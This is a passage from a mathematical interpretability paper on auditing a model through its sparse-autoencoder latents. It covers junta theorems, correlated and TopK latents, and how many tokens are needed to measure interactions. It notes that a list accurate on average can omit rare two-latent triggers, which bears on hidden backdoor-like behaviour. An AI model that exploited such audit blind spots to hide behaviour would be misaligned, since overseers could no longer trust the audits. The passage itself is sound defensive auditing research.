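If f is monotone, Dinur and colleagues can replace the rounded polynomial with a monotone DNF of width d that has the same kind of limit on its number of ANDs. An auditor could read such a DNF directly as a list of triggers. Bourgain's token-dependent lists and Hatami's pseudo-juntas assume only low total influence, and neither has a comparable limit on the length of the whole list.

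*On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture*, whose proofs came from ChatGPT 6, also shows that decision lists can approximate functions with little weight at high levels. A decision list is an ordered list of rules, each with a set of latents and an answer, and it outputs the answer of the first rule whose latents are all on. If the weight from level k upwards is at most ε/√k, each rule needs at most 2^(O(k))/ε^(O(1)) latents, but the result does not bound the number of rules.

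### Gluing together small uniform cubes

Kindler and Safra's result weakens at small p because it relies on hypercontractivity. Dinur and colleagues avoid this by reducing the problem to p = 1/2, where the theorem is strong.

We can sample from the p-biased measure in two steps. First, we choose a random set S of latents, including each independently with probability 2p, and turn all the others off. Then we turn each latent in S on or off with a fair coin flip. Each latent is on with probability 2p × 1/2 = p, independently of the rest. The p-biased measure is therefore an average, over S, of uniform measures on smaller cubes. In the running example, S contains 256 latents on average, of which about 128 are on.

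The function f is still ε-close to degree d on these small cubes, on average over the choice of S. The Kindler–Safra theorem gives a yes/no junta g_S of exact degree d on each cube.

Most pairs of juntas agree exactly where their random sets overlap. In a typical pair, each set has about 256 latents, and the overlap T has about 181. Both juntas approximate the same function f on patterns that use only latents in T, so they must be close to each other on those patterns. Two juntas of bounded size that differ at all differ on at least a fixed fraction of patterns, so if they are close enough, they are identical on T.

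This makes it possible to choose the coefficients of a single polynomial by vote. For each set A of at most d latents, look at all the small cubes that contain A and take the most common value of the coefficient of A. The vote makes sense because forcing latents off deletes some on/off terms and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. (Filmus had used random sub-cubes for degree 1.)

The limit on the number of terms comes from the same vote. If A wins a non-zero coefficient, then at least half of the small cubes containing A gave it one. A random S contains A with probability (2p)^e, where e is the size of A, so A appears as a non-zero term in at least a fraction (2p)^e/2 of all the small cubes. Each small cube has at most K non-zero terms, for some K that depends only on d. The number of winning sets of size e is therefore at most

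K ÷ ((2p)^e/2) = 2K/(2p)^e.

A last step adjusts some coefficients so that g is 0 or 1 whenever at most d latents are on. This can add terms, which enlarges the constant. The polynomial from the vote already equals f on all but an O(ε) fraction of tokens, so an auditor who only wanted a list could skip this step.

### How long the list is

Applying the limit to the empty set T bounds the whole list. Leaving constants aside for the moment:

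| Terms | Possible in the dictionary | 1/p^e | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 65,536 | 512 | 128 times |
| Pairs | 2.1 billion | 262,144 | 8,192 times |
| Triples | 47 trillion | 134 million | 350,000 times |

At a fixed firing rate, adding latents to the dictionary does not lengthen the list. In real dictionaries, though, the number of latents that are on together, L, stays roughly fixed as n grows. So 1/p = n/L rises, and the bound on pairs grows as n², as fast as the number of possible pairs. The bound therefore stays smaller than the number of possible pairs by a factor of L²/2, which is 8,192 for L = 128. For the dictionary of 16 million latents, the bound is on the order of 16 billion pairs. Rarer firing on its own raises the bound, and the saving over checking every pair comes from L.

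The constant for pairs is reasonably small when d = 2. Each junta g_S then depends on at most four latents and has at most six pair terms. Setting K = 6 in the vote count gives at most 12/(2p)² = 3/p² pairs, or 786,432, which a program could work through. By the same argument, each latent has at most 1,536 partners out of a possible 65,535. At d = 3 the juntas can have 12 latents and 66 pairs, and the bound rises to 8.7 million pairs and 7.4 billion triples, which is too many triples for people to read.

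The constant in front of ε is much worse. At d = 2, the explicit factors in the proof multiply to more than a thousand, even before including the constant from the Kindler–Safra theorem. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee unless ε is far below 0.001. The error is much smaller in our examples, where rounding the sum of 26 latents reproduces the OR exactly, but we chose these examples.

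The theorem covers one output at a time, so a model that scores thousands of possible next words has thousands of separate lists. It also assumes that the latents fire independently and at the same rate, which may not be true in a language model.

The output must also be yes/no. This last condition matters most, because an output with a continuous range can add up 65,536 separate effects without taking an impossible value. Dinur and colleagues note that their results extend to outputs with any fixed finite set of values. An auditor could also turn a score into a yes/no output with a cutoff, but the result may no longer have low degree. For example, the warning that goes off when at least 128 latents are active applies a cutoff to a purely additive count, and the warning's mean level is 18.

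### Nearly constant functions

Dinur and colleagues prove that a yes/no function ε-close to degree d is O(ε^(1/m) + p)-close to always yes or always no, where m depends only on d. When ε and p are small, every such function therefore almost always gives the same answer, just as the sum of 26 latents is almost always 0. The best possible m is 2 for d = 1 and 4 for d = 2, and in general it lies between d + 1 and 2d.

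Their example for d = 2 uses the polynomial P(z) = z(3 − z)/2, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and first takes another value at z = 4. Let z be the number of active latents among a chosen 128. At p = 1/512, z averages 0.25 and reaches 4 or more on only about one token in 7,800. Rounding P(z) gives the rule "yes when exactly one or two of the 128 are active", which is within 0.0007 of degree 2 but outputs yes on 22% of tokens. Expanded in terms of the individual latents, P(z) has 128 single-latent terms with coefficient 1 and 8,128 pairwise terms with coefficient −1.

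At degree 2, "close to constant" can be a loose description, because the fourth root of a small number need not be small (for ε = 0.0007 it is 0.16). But for any fixed d, the distance from constant goes to zero as ε and p do. An output that is yes on half of all tokens must therefore have at least some fixed amount of weight above level d once p is small. For instance, the OR of 355 latents has a weight of 0.077 above level 1, which is 31% of its variance. The theorem is most informative about outputs that are rarely yes or rarely no.

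A small average error may mean little for those outputs, because always answering "no" can achieve it. For the OR of 26 latents, that answer is right on 95% of tokens. Dinur and colleagues also show that f is O(ε^(1/M))-close to a yes/no function of exact degree d, for some M that depends on d. If that larger error is acceptable, a junta is enough, which for the 26 latents means a single latent or the constant answer "no". We need the full list of 26 only when the error must be as small as ε.

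Even with an error of order ε, a list can omit the behaviour an auditor fears most. A trigger that requires two particular latents fires on one token in 262,144, so ignoring it adds 0.0000038 to the error. With a total allowed error of 0.001, a list could leave out about 262 such triggers and still satisfy the theorem. Ruling out a particular rare trigger would require an error smaller than the fraction of tokens on which it fires.

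## Correlated latents, unequal firing rates and a fixed number of active latents

The theorems so far assumed that all latents fire independently and at the same rate. Real latents are correlated and fire at different rates, but researchers often build the same assumptions into artificial test data. In a toy experiment in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, up to 100 known features each fire independently on 20% of inputs.

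### A few latents fire far more often than the rest

Unequal rates are the easier problem, because the p-biased expansion already allows each latent its own rate p_i. But they change which pairs matter.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on search models and counted how often each latent occurred in a large document collection. The counts roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common word in a language occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. The main exception was a group of very frequent latents. These counts are for search models over documents, so they are only a rough guide to how often a language model's latents fire per token.

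Suppose the running example followed the same law, with no latent firing on more than half of all tokens. Keeping L at 128 then requires the latent of rank i to fire at a rate of 14.7/i or 1/2, whichever is smaller.

| | Equal rates | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens | 0 | 147 |
| Rate of the median latent | 1/512 | about 1/2,200 |
| Sum of p_i p_j over all pairs | 8,192 | 8,185 |
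| Share of that sum from pairs with a latent above 10% | 0 | 51% |

If latents fire independently, the sum of p_i p_j over pairs is the average number of pairs that are on together. It equals (L² − Σp_i²)/2, so for a fixed L it hardly depends on how the rates are spread. But under Zipf's law, half of the sum comes from the 0.4% of pairs that include at least one of the 147 most frequent latents. Two latents at the top of the ranking fire together on a quarter of tokens, while two median latents do so on about one token in five million.

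### What the dense latents are

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Their figures imply that about 105 of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B are dense.

There is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, and are not just an accident of training that a better method would remove. Sun and colleagues trained a dictionary on that layer, then deleted the directions that its dense latents span from the model's activations. A new dictionary trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new dictionary still had dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They don't show that each dense latent has a clear meaning.

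Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens belong to antipodal pairs. The two latents in such a pair have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, so they work like the positive and negative halves of a single number. An activation that pushes one latent above its threshold pushes the other further below its own, so the two should rarely fire together. If they were independent and each fired on 30% of tokens, they would fire together on 9% of tokens.

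Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain, which were fewer than half, into six classes:

- **Position latents** track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- **Context-binding latents** stay on for long stretches and follow the current main idea. One antipodal pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
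- **Nullspace latents** have little direct effect on which token comes next, but some of them regulate how confident the prediction is.
- **Alphabet latents** raise or lower the scores of next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- **Meaningful-word latents** respond to whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, as opposed to a word like "the" or "in".
- **PCA latents** reconstruct the direction in which the activations vary most.

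Two of these classes probably interact with many other latents. When Sun and colleagues amplified a context-binding latent, a language model acting as judge could usually match the resulting text to passages from the same document on which the latent had fired. For the pairs that steered best, the judge rated the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases, compared with 53% to 80% when the passages came from other documents. The latent's effect seems to depend on what else is in the context, which is an interaction in our terms.

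The nullspace latents appear to work through a step that divides the activation vector by its size. Freezing that step removed much of their effect on the model's confidence. A latent that works this way rescales the contributions of all the others, so it has a joint effect with each of them.

There are few enough dense latents to treat separately. The 147 in our example form only 10,731 pairs among themselves, and a program could check them all. The theorems for fair coins also work reasonably well for dense latents, since the noise level ρ in the hypercontractive inequality is 0.48 at a firing rate of 10% and 0.56 at 30%, compared with 0.577 for a fair coin and 0.206 at a rate of 1/512.

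### Two latents from one topic

Correlation between latents is a bigger problem. Suppose two latents fire only in text about chess, which makes up 1% of all tokens. Each fires on 19.5% of the chess tokens, independently of the other, so each has an overall rate of 1/512.

Both latents fire on 3.8% of chess tokens, or one in 2,621 of all tokens. If they fired independently at their overall rates, they would fire together on only one token in 262,144, which is 100 times less often. In general, this factor is one divided by the topic's share of the text. Their correlation is still only 0.19, because most firings of either latent occur without the other.

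This modest correlation is enough to ruin the p-biased basis:

| Average at p = 1/512 | Independent | Same topic |
|---|---|---|
| φ_{1,2} | 0 | 0.19 |
| φ_{1,2} × φ_{1} | 0 | 4.4 |
| φ_{1,2} squared | 1 | 99.6 |

The pair's basis function equals 511 when both latents fire, so its averages are very sensitive to how often that happens. It is no longer orthogonal to the constant function or to the single-latent functions, and its average square is about 100 instead of 1.

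Take f = y_1 + y_2, which has no interaction. The average of f·φ_{1,2} would be 0 if the latents were independent, but for the chess latents it is 0.39. Its square is 0.15, about 32 times the variance of f, so the variance is no longer the sum of the squared coefficients. Putting 0.39 into the bridge formula gives a joint effect of 198. When latents are correlated, the coefficient mixes interaction with correlation, and here it comes entirely from correlation.

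Single latents are also credited with effects they don't have. If f = y_2, latent 1 has no effect on the output, but the output averages 0.19 higher when latent 1 is on than when it is off.

Correlation does not change the joint effects, the on/off coefficients or the degree, because these depend on the values of f on particular patterns and not on how probable those patterns are. It only affects attempts to estimate the joint effects from averages over text. Within chess text, the latents are independent and the p-biased formulas work with p = 0.195. An auditor who knew the topics could analyse each one separately, but a real text can belong to many overlapping topics.

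### How correlated real latents are

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured the correlation between the on/off values of every pair of latents in a dictionary for GPT-2 large, which had 20,480 latents with 64 active on average. Over 35 million tokens, the average absolute correlation across the roughly 209 million pairs was 0.0023.

For rare latents, an average correlation this small can still indicate substantial dependence. Two latents with the same rate p that never fire together have a correlation of −p/(1 − p), which is −0.0031 at this dictionary's average rate of 1/320. The measured average is nearly as large as it would be if most pairs never fired together, and well above the roughly 0.0001 that sampling error alone would produce. The average also implies that at most 1.2% of pairs, which is still about 2.4 million, can be as correlated as the two chess latents.

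Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* reports that latents in GPT-2 Small fire together in clusters. One cluster seems to represent positions within a web address. Most latents in these clusters are still interpretable on their own, and the clusters become smaller and less common as dictionaries get wider. This is encouraging for wide dictionaries like the running example.

Training can also hide correlation. *A is for Absorption* (2024) considers two features, "starts with S" and the word "short". The second never occurs without the first. A dictionary can save an active latent by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off whenever "short" fires. The paper reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the dictionary learned each one perfectly, but when one fired only alongside another, absorption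 appeared. Two features that always occur together can thus become two latents that never do. (The original "starts with S" feature is then the sum of the two latents.)

### A decomposition for dependent latents

The orthogonal decomposition from earlier, known as functional ANOVA, has a generalised form for dependent inputs. It still writes f as a sum of pieces f_S, one for each set S of latents, but each f_S only has to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller set contained in S. The pieces for latent 1 and latent 2 can therefore be correlated with each other, but the piece for the pair must be uncorrelated with both.

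For a long time this decomposition had no explicit formula. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) supplies one for inputs with finitely many values. For on/off latents, the basis function for S is

(parity of the latents in S) ÷ (probability of their current on/off pattern).

This works because the product of this function and any function g of a proper subset of S averages to zero. Averaging weights each pattern by its probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the unweighted sum of parity × g over all patterns. At least one latent in S does not affect g, and switching it flips the parity, so the terms cancel in pairs. When the latents are independent, the formula reduces to φ_S up to a constant factor.

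For two latents, we can work out the interaction's variance by hand. The pair's piece is some number a times the basis function. The other pieces are additive, so the whole joint effect J must come from this one. The joint effect of the basis function is the sum of 1/P over the four on/off patterns, where P is a pattern's probability. Hence a = J ÷ Σ(1/P), and the variance of the pair's piece is

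J² ÷ Σ(1/P).

With independent latents this equals p²q²J², as before. For the chess latents it is 67 times larger, and the pair's share of the variance changes a great deal:

| Pair's share of the variance at p = 1/512 | Independent | Same topic |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 99.6% | 67% |
| OR | 0.1% | 7% |
| XOR | 0.4% | 33% |

The earlier finding that XOR is almost additive for rare latents therefore depends on the latents firing independently. For two latents from the same topic, a third of XOR's variance comes from their interaction. An auditor who relied on overall firing rates would underestimate how much such interactions matter.

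The generalised decomposition correctly assigns no interaction to f = y_1 + y_2. But about 16% of that function's variance comes from the covariance between the two single-latent pieces, so it can't be attributed to either latent alone. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) therefore replaces the usual single index of a set's importance with three indices.

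The pieces are also much harder to compute. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that we can no longer find them one at a time, starting from the smallest sets, because the pieces depend on one another. Ferrere and colleagues find them by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for every possible pattern. They put the practical limit at around 10,000 patterns, and 14 on/off latents already have 16,384.

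For larger problems, they keep only some of the basis functions. On 60,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, single pixels explained 54% of the variance in a network's output, and the calculation took ten seconds. Using 10,000 basis functions raised this to 86% and took 15 minutes. They searched for interactions only among neighbouring pixels. Latents have no obvious equivalent of neighbouring pixels, and there are 84 times as many latents as pixels.

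### Patterns that never occur

The most serious difficulty is that the decomposition may not be unique. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) proves that it exists and is unique if, however the inputs are split into two groups, the probability of each pattern is at least a fixed fraction M of what it would be if the groups were independent. The chess latents on their own satisfy this condition with M = 0.8. Two latents that never fire together do not satisfy it for any M above zero.

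Ferrere and colleagues work through the case where two latents are never on together, so only three patterns occur: neither on, only the first on, and only the second on. A constant and two single-latent terms can match any three outputs, which makes the pair term redundant, and they leave it out to get the simplest description. On these three patterns, OR, XOR and y_1 + y_2 are the same function.

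This is a sensible way to describe the model's behaviour on the text it has seen. But the model might do something unexpected if both latents ever fired together, and an auditor could not discover this by analysing the existing text. The problem extends beyond antipodal pairs, because any sample of text contains only a minute fraction of the 2^65,536 possible patterns. Ferrere and colleagues note that every decomposition of this kind has the same problem when many combinations are missing from the data.

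The same problem arises if we keep the activation strengths. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the explicit formula to continuous inputs, but the extension requires a probability density that stays above some positive level across the whole range. A latent's strength is exactly zero on most tokens, so it has no such density.

### When exactly k latents are active

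TopK dictionaries, such as those that Gao and colleagues trained, add another dependence between latents, because exactly k latents are active on every token (provided the k largest values are positive). Mathematicians call the set of on/off strings with exactly k ones a slice of the cube. Levinson's dictionary used BatchTopK, a variant that fixes only the average number of active latents per token over a batch, so its on/off strings do not all lie on a single slice.

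On a slice, y_1 + … + y_n always equals k. This means that a function can have many different polynomials. With k = 128, for example, whenever latent 1 is on, exactly 127 others are on too, so

y_1 = (1/127) × (the sum of y_1y_j over all other latents j).

The left side is the effect of a single latent and the right side is a sum of 65,535 pair interactions, but the two are equal on every token, so we cannot determine which description is correct using text from a TopK dictionary. But an experimenter can find out by switching latents on and off directly, since the decoder accepts any number of active latents.

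We can restore uniqueness by allowing only harmonic polynomials, meaning polynomials whose partial derivatives with respect to all the y_i add up to zero. Every function on the slice has exactly one harmonic polynomial with no repeated variables, according to *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* (2018), and its parts of different degree are orthogonal. The harmonic version of y_1 is

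k/n + (1/n) × (the sum of y_1 − y_j over all j),

which compares latent 1 with the average latent.

Filmus (2014), in *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube*, built an explicit orthogonal basis from such comparisons. Number the latents from 1 to n. The basis function for a single latent b is the sum of y_a − y_b over all latents a that come before it. For three latents, this gives y_1 − y_2 and y_1 + y_2 − 2y_3. For a larger set B = {b_1, …, b_d}, in increasing order, we multiply differences together:

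χ_B = Σ (y_{a_1} − y_{b_1}) × … × (y_{a_d} − y_{b_d}).

The sum runs over all choices of distinct latents a_1, …, a_d outside B in which each a_i comes before b_i. A set B has no basis function if no such choice exists, so there are n − 1 functions for single latents instead of n. The basis is orthogonal under any distribution that is unchanged by permuting the latents.

This basis has the drawback of depending on how the latents are numbered. Latent 2's function compares it only with latent 1, while the last latent's function compares it with all the others. An auditor therefore learns little from a single coefficient. *The Fourier Transform of Restrictions of Functions on the Slice* (2021) notes that the basis function for a set on the slice differs significantly from the one for the same set on the full cube. However, the level weights do not depend on the numbering, so we can still use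 them to measure how much of the variance comes from pairs or triples.

Influence also needs a new definition, because we cannot switch one latent without changing the number of active latents. Filmus uses half the average squared change in the output when two latents swap values. Summing this over all pairs and dividing by n gives a total influence that weights level d by d(n + 1 − d)/n, which is almost exactly d when n is large. Dividing the total influence by the variance then gives approximately the mean level, as before.

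For small groups of latents, the fixed total hardly matters. If all sets of 128 latents are equally likely, the chance that a given pair is on together is

(128 × 127)/(65,536 × 65,535),

which is 0.8% below the independent value of 1/512². The correlation between two latents is −1/65,535, compared with 0.19 for the chess latents. The chance that a given triple is on is 2.3% lower than under independence, and for a set of ten it is 30% lower.

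A function of the whole dictionary, by contrast, can be constant because the number of active latents is fixed. In a TopK dictionary with k = 128, the warning that goes off when at least 128 latents are active is always on, and the parity of all 65,536 latents never changes, so both have zero variance. In an additive function, adding the same amount to every latent's effect only shifts the output by a constant, so we can learn from text how the effects differ from one another but not their common level.

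## How many interactions occur in text, and how many tokens it takes to measure them

Suppose an auditor sets out to check the interactions in the running example one at a time. The length of the job depends on which sets of latents count. The auditor could check every possible set, or only the sets that fire together somewhere in a large body of text, or only the sets that are on together on one particular token. For a billion tokens of text, and latents that fire independently at the same rate, these lists have very different lengths:

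| Latents in the set | Possible sets | Fire together somewhere in a billion tokens | On together on a token with 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 billion | all of them | 8,128 |
| 3 | 47 trillion | all but about 27 billion | 341,376 |
| 4 | 770 quadrillion | about 11 quadrillion | 10.7 million |

The possible sets and the sets on one token are simple counts of combinations, chosen from 65,536 latents and from 128. The middle column also depends on the firing rate. A particular set of k latents is all on with probability p^k, so over N tokens the expected number of times it fires together is

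N p^k.

In a billion tokens at p = 1/512, the expected number of tokens on which all k features in a set fire together, Np^k, is about 3,800 for a pair, 7 for a triple and 0.015 for a set of four. If the tokens are independent, the chance that a set never fires together is about e^(−Np^k), which is effectively zero for a pair, 0.06% for a triple and 98.6% for a set of four.

The list for a single token is enough to explain the output on that token. Only the on/off terms whose latents are all on contribute, so 128 active latents give at most 8,128 pair terms, which a program can go through quickly. But the next token has a different list, and the lists may have little in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured a similar kind of overlap for neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it selected the 10% of neurons that seemed to matter most. The neurons selected in at least half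 of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's selection. For much larger units, such as attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the method.

All three lists count sets that could interact, but most may have no joint effect. For yes/no outputs of low degree, the sparse-junta theorem limits how many sets need a term.

### Counting in real text

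Real latents don't fire independently, so the counts are much more uneven. Two latents from the same narrow topic can fire together 100 times as often as they would if they were independent, while other pairs rarely fire together.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how often latents in adjacent layers fire together, for about 6 billion pairs. To avoid chance correlations, it treated ten or fewer joint firings as none. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had ten or fewer after 2 million tokens, and 86% still did after 10 million. Increasing the sample from 10 million to 100 million tokens changed little, and the sets of pairs with no joint firings at all were 97.7% the same. Many of these pairs therefore seem to have no joint firings for some reason other than a small sample. Some may include a latent that almost never fires.

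Counting also requires a fixed definition of firing. In a BatchTopK dictionary, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson therefore used 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each latent that reproduced its usual firing rate. The correlations described earlier were measured on 35 million tokens with these thresholds. At that dictionary's average firing rate of 1/320, two independent latents fire together about 340 times in a sample of that size, and three fire together about once.

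### When the dictionary grows

Suppose the number of latents n grows while L, the average number active, stays at 128. The firing rate is L/n, so it falls. The number of possible pairs grows as n²/2, and the expected count for each pair, N L²/n², shrinks at the same pace. Their product is N L²/2, or about 8.2 trillion joint firings in a billion tokens, and it doesn't depend on n. A wider dictionary spreads the same number of joint firings over more pairs:

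| Latents | Firing rate | Possible pairs | Pairs on a token with 128 active | Expected joint firings per pair in a billion tokens | Pairs that fire together at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1/512 | 2.1 billion | 8,128 | 3,800 | all |
| 1,048,576 | 1/8,192 | 550 billion | 8,128 | 15 | nearly all |
| 16 million | 1/125,000 | 128 trillion | 8,128 | 0.064 | 6% |

It takes about (n/L)^k tokens to see a typical set of k latents fire together once, so doubling the width n multiplies the text needed by four for pairs and by eight for triples. In the sparsest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, latents fire on 1 in 100,000 tokens. At that rate, an independent pair fires together an average of 0.1 times in a billion tokens, and about 90% of such pairs never fire together in that sample.

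### Why coefficients are cheap to estimate and joint effects are not

We estimate the p-biased coefficient of a set S from text by averaging f·φ_S over N independent tokens. If the output f lies between −1 and 1, the average square of f·φ_S is at most the average of φ_S², which is 1 for every set and every firing rate p. The standard error is therefore at most 1/√N. Ten thousand tokens give a standard error of at most 0.01, even for a set of four features with p = 1/512.

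This is less useful than it sounds, because the coefficients shrink with p. By the bridge formula, the coefficient of a set of k latents is (pq)^(k/2) times its average joint effect. At p = 1/512, a pair with an average joint effect of 1 has a coefficient of 0.0019, so an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true value.

To know the joint effect to within e, we need the coefficient to within e(pq)^(k/2). That takes about

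s²/(e²p^k)

tokens, where s is the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the output among tokens on which the latents in S have the same on/off setting. For s = 1 and e = 0.1:

| Latents in the set | Coefficient if the average joint effect is 1 | Tokens needed to measure the joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 51,200 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 26 million |
| 3 | 0.000086 | 13 billion |
| 4 | 0.0000038 | 6.9 trillion |

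The joint effect of a pair of latents compares four averages, one for each on/off setting. Out of 26 million tokens, nearly all have neither latent on, about 51,000 have only the first on, about 51,000 have only the second on, and 100 have both on. The standard errors of the four averages are 0.0002, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.1, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 tokens with both on. The only way to get more of these tokens is to use more text. Each latent added to the set makes tokens with every latent on 512 times rarer.

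A small standard error can also be misleading when it comes from rare events. For example, the "both fire" function has a pair coefficient of 0.0019. In 96% of samples of 10,000 tokens, the two latents never fire together and the estimate is exactly zero. In most of the others, they fire together once and the estimate is 511/10,000 = 0.051, which is 26 times too large. The estimates are right on average, but almost every individual estimate has a large relative error.

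All of this assumes the latents are independent. Two latents from the same topic fire together more often, so measuring their interaction takes less text. But other latents from that topic can bias the estimate, and more tokens don't remove that bias.

### Testing billions of pairs at once

An auditor who tests every pair also has to account for false positives. Even if no pair interacts, the usual 5% test, which flags pairs whose estimated joint effect is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, would flag about 107 million pairs.

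The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 2.1 billion pairs, this raises the cutoff from 1.96 to 6.7 standard errors. The increase is small because the tails of a bell curve fall off fast. With noise s = 1, measuring one pair chosen in advance to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 million tokens. Measuring all 2.1 billion pairs to within 0.1, with 95% confidence in the whole set, takes about 1.2 billion tokens, only 12 times as many.

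For all 47 trillion triples, the cutoff is 8.0 standard errors and the cost is about 860 billion tokens. Most of that comes from the rarity of each triple, since even one triple chosen in advance takes about 52 billion. (These cutoffs rely on a bell curve far out in its tails, so an output with occasional extreme values would need more text.)

In the running example, a large but realistic experiment could measure pairs, but triples are much harder. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, where the activation rate is 1/125,000, measuring even one pair to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1.6 trillion tokens.

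### The low-degree algorithm

An auditor might instead try to learn the whole function, without insisting on an accurate value for each interaction. Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993) introduced the standard method, now called the low-degree algorithm. In its basic form it uses random examples in which each input is on half the time:

1. Choose a degree d.
2. For every set of at most d inputs, estimate the Fourier coefficient by averaging the output times the parity of that set. One batch of examples can serve for every set.
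3. Add up the estimated terms to get a polynomial, and answer yes or no according to its sign.

Parseval's theorem implies that the average squared difference between f and the polynomial is the weight of f above level d plus the sum of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients. If f is always −1 or +1, the polynomial's sign can be wrong only where the polynomial differs from f by at least 1, so the fraction of wrong answers is at most the average squared difference. O'Donnell points out that the method reduces a question about learning a function to a question about how much weight the function has at high levels.

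Many examples are needed because there are about n^d coefficients to estimate. For their squared errors to add up to less than ε, each squared error must be smaller than about ε/n^d. For a function of exact degree d with outputs between −1 and 1, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, give the resulting number of examples as (2n^d/ε) log(2n^d/δ), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 65,536 fair inputs, with d = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2.2 trillion examples.

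Eskenazis and Ivanisvili found that the algorithm needs far fewer examples if it discards every coefficient whose estimate is small. This is safe because the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality bounds a certain sum of powers of the coefficients by a constant that depends on d but not on n. A bounded function of degree d can therefore have only a limited number of large coefficients, and the small ones contribute little in total. The number of examples then grows only as log n. In the case above, their bound is about 170 million examples even if the constant is 1, its smallest possible value, and doubling the number of inputs adds about 5%. *An m^2.943 Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (2026) shows that the constant grows no faster than a fixed power of the degree, which reduces the number of examples needed at high degrees.

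These results are for fair inputs. Furst, Jackson and Smith (1991), in *Improved Learning of AC0 Functions*, extended the low-degree algorithm to independent inputs with unequal and unknown rates. Their version estimates each input's rate from the examples, uses that estimate to centre and scale the input, as φ does, and replaces parities with products of the scaled inputs. The remaining steps are almost the same, except that it caps the absolute value of each estimated coefficient at 1, because no coefficient of a function with outputs −1 and +1 can be larger.

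Their guarantee gets much worse as inputs become rare. Let β be the largest value of 1/p_i or 1/(1 − p_i) for any input, which is 512 in the running example. The number of examples they require is

64 d² n^(3d) β^(2d+2) (1/ε) ln(4n/δ),

or about 6 × 10^49 for pairs. This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which rare firing did not make coefficients harder to estimate. But most of this number allows for errors in the estimated rates, which affect every basis function at once. If the rates are known exactly, an intermediate step in their proof needs only about 5 × 10^18 examples. The remaining dependence on β comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest possible value of φ_S (511 for a pair) and ignores the fact that φ_S is rarely that large. Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance into account. It brings the requirement down to about 18 trillion, which is what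 the same argument gives for fair inputs.

Rare firing causes more trouble when we ask whether a low degree is enough. For circuits of M AND and OR gates arranged in a fixed number of layers c, Furst and colleagues prove that the weight above level (5β log₂(4M/ε))^(c+2) is at most ε/2. With β = 512 and ε = 0.1, this level is in the trillions even for a single gate, far more than the number of latents. Later work often excludes rarely active inputs by assumption. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009), for example, requires the average of each ±1 input to stay a constant distance from −1 and +1, but at p = 1/512 that average is 0.996.

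Correlated inputs need a different argument, because there is usually no explicit orthogonal basis. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) proved that fitting low-degree polynomials still works for a large class of correlated inputs. The main condition is that if we repeatedly redraw one input at a time, given the current values of the others, the results must soon depend very little on the starting values, even when we hold any of the inputs fixed. This result is promising for latents, but text with sharply separated topics could violate the condition. A chess token has many chess latents on at once, and redrawing them one at a time may hardly ever turn it into a cookery token.

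All of these algorithms aim for a small average error. As with sparse juntas, a small average error does little to limit the error on any particular rare pair, so an auditor who cares about that pair still needs the 26 million tokens.

### When two latents never fire together

For large sets, and for pairs in very wide dictionaries, the most common count is zero. If a pair fires together with probability r on each token, the chance that it never does so in N independent tokens is (1 − r)^N, which falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/N. So after N tokens without a joint firing, we can say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/N. For a billion tokens, that is one token in about 330 million. To make the same statement about all 2.1 billion pairs at once, we have to raise the bound to about 24.5/N.

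Tokens from the same document are not independent, which can weaken the bound a great deal. Neuronpedia's 3.1 million tokens for latent 29,725 come from only 24,576 prompts. If all the tokens were independent, the bound would be about one token in a million. But some pairs might fire together many times in certain kinds of document and never elsewhere. For those pairs, counting prompts is safer and gives a bound of one prompt in 8,192.

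Whether a count of zero joint firings is surprising depends on the firing rates. If two latents each fire on 1 in 512 tokens, independence predicts about 3,800 joint firings in a billion tokens, so a count of zero means that something prevents them from firing together. They might be the two halves of an antipodal pair, or one might have absorbed the other. If each fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, about nine out of ten independent pairs have a count of zero in the same sample, so a zero is almost no evidence of dependence.

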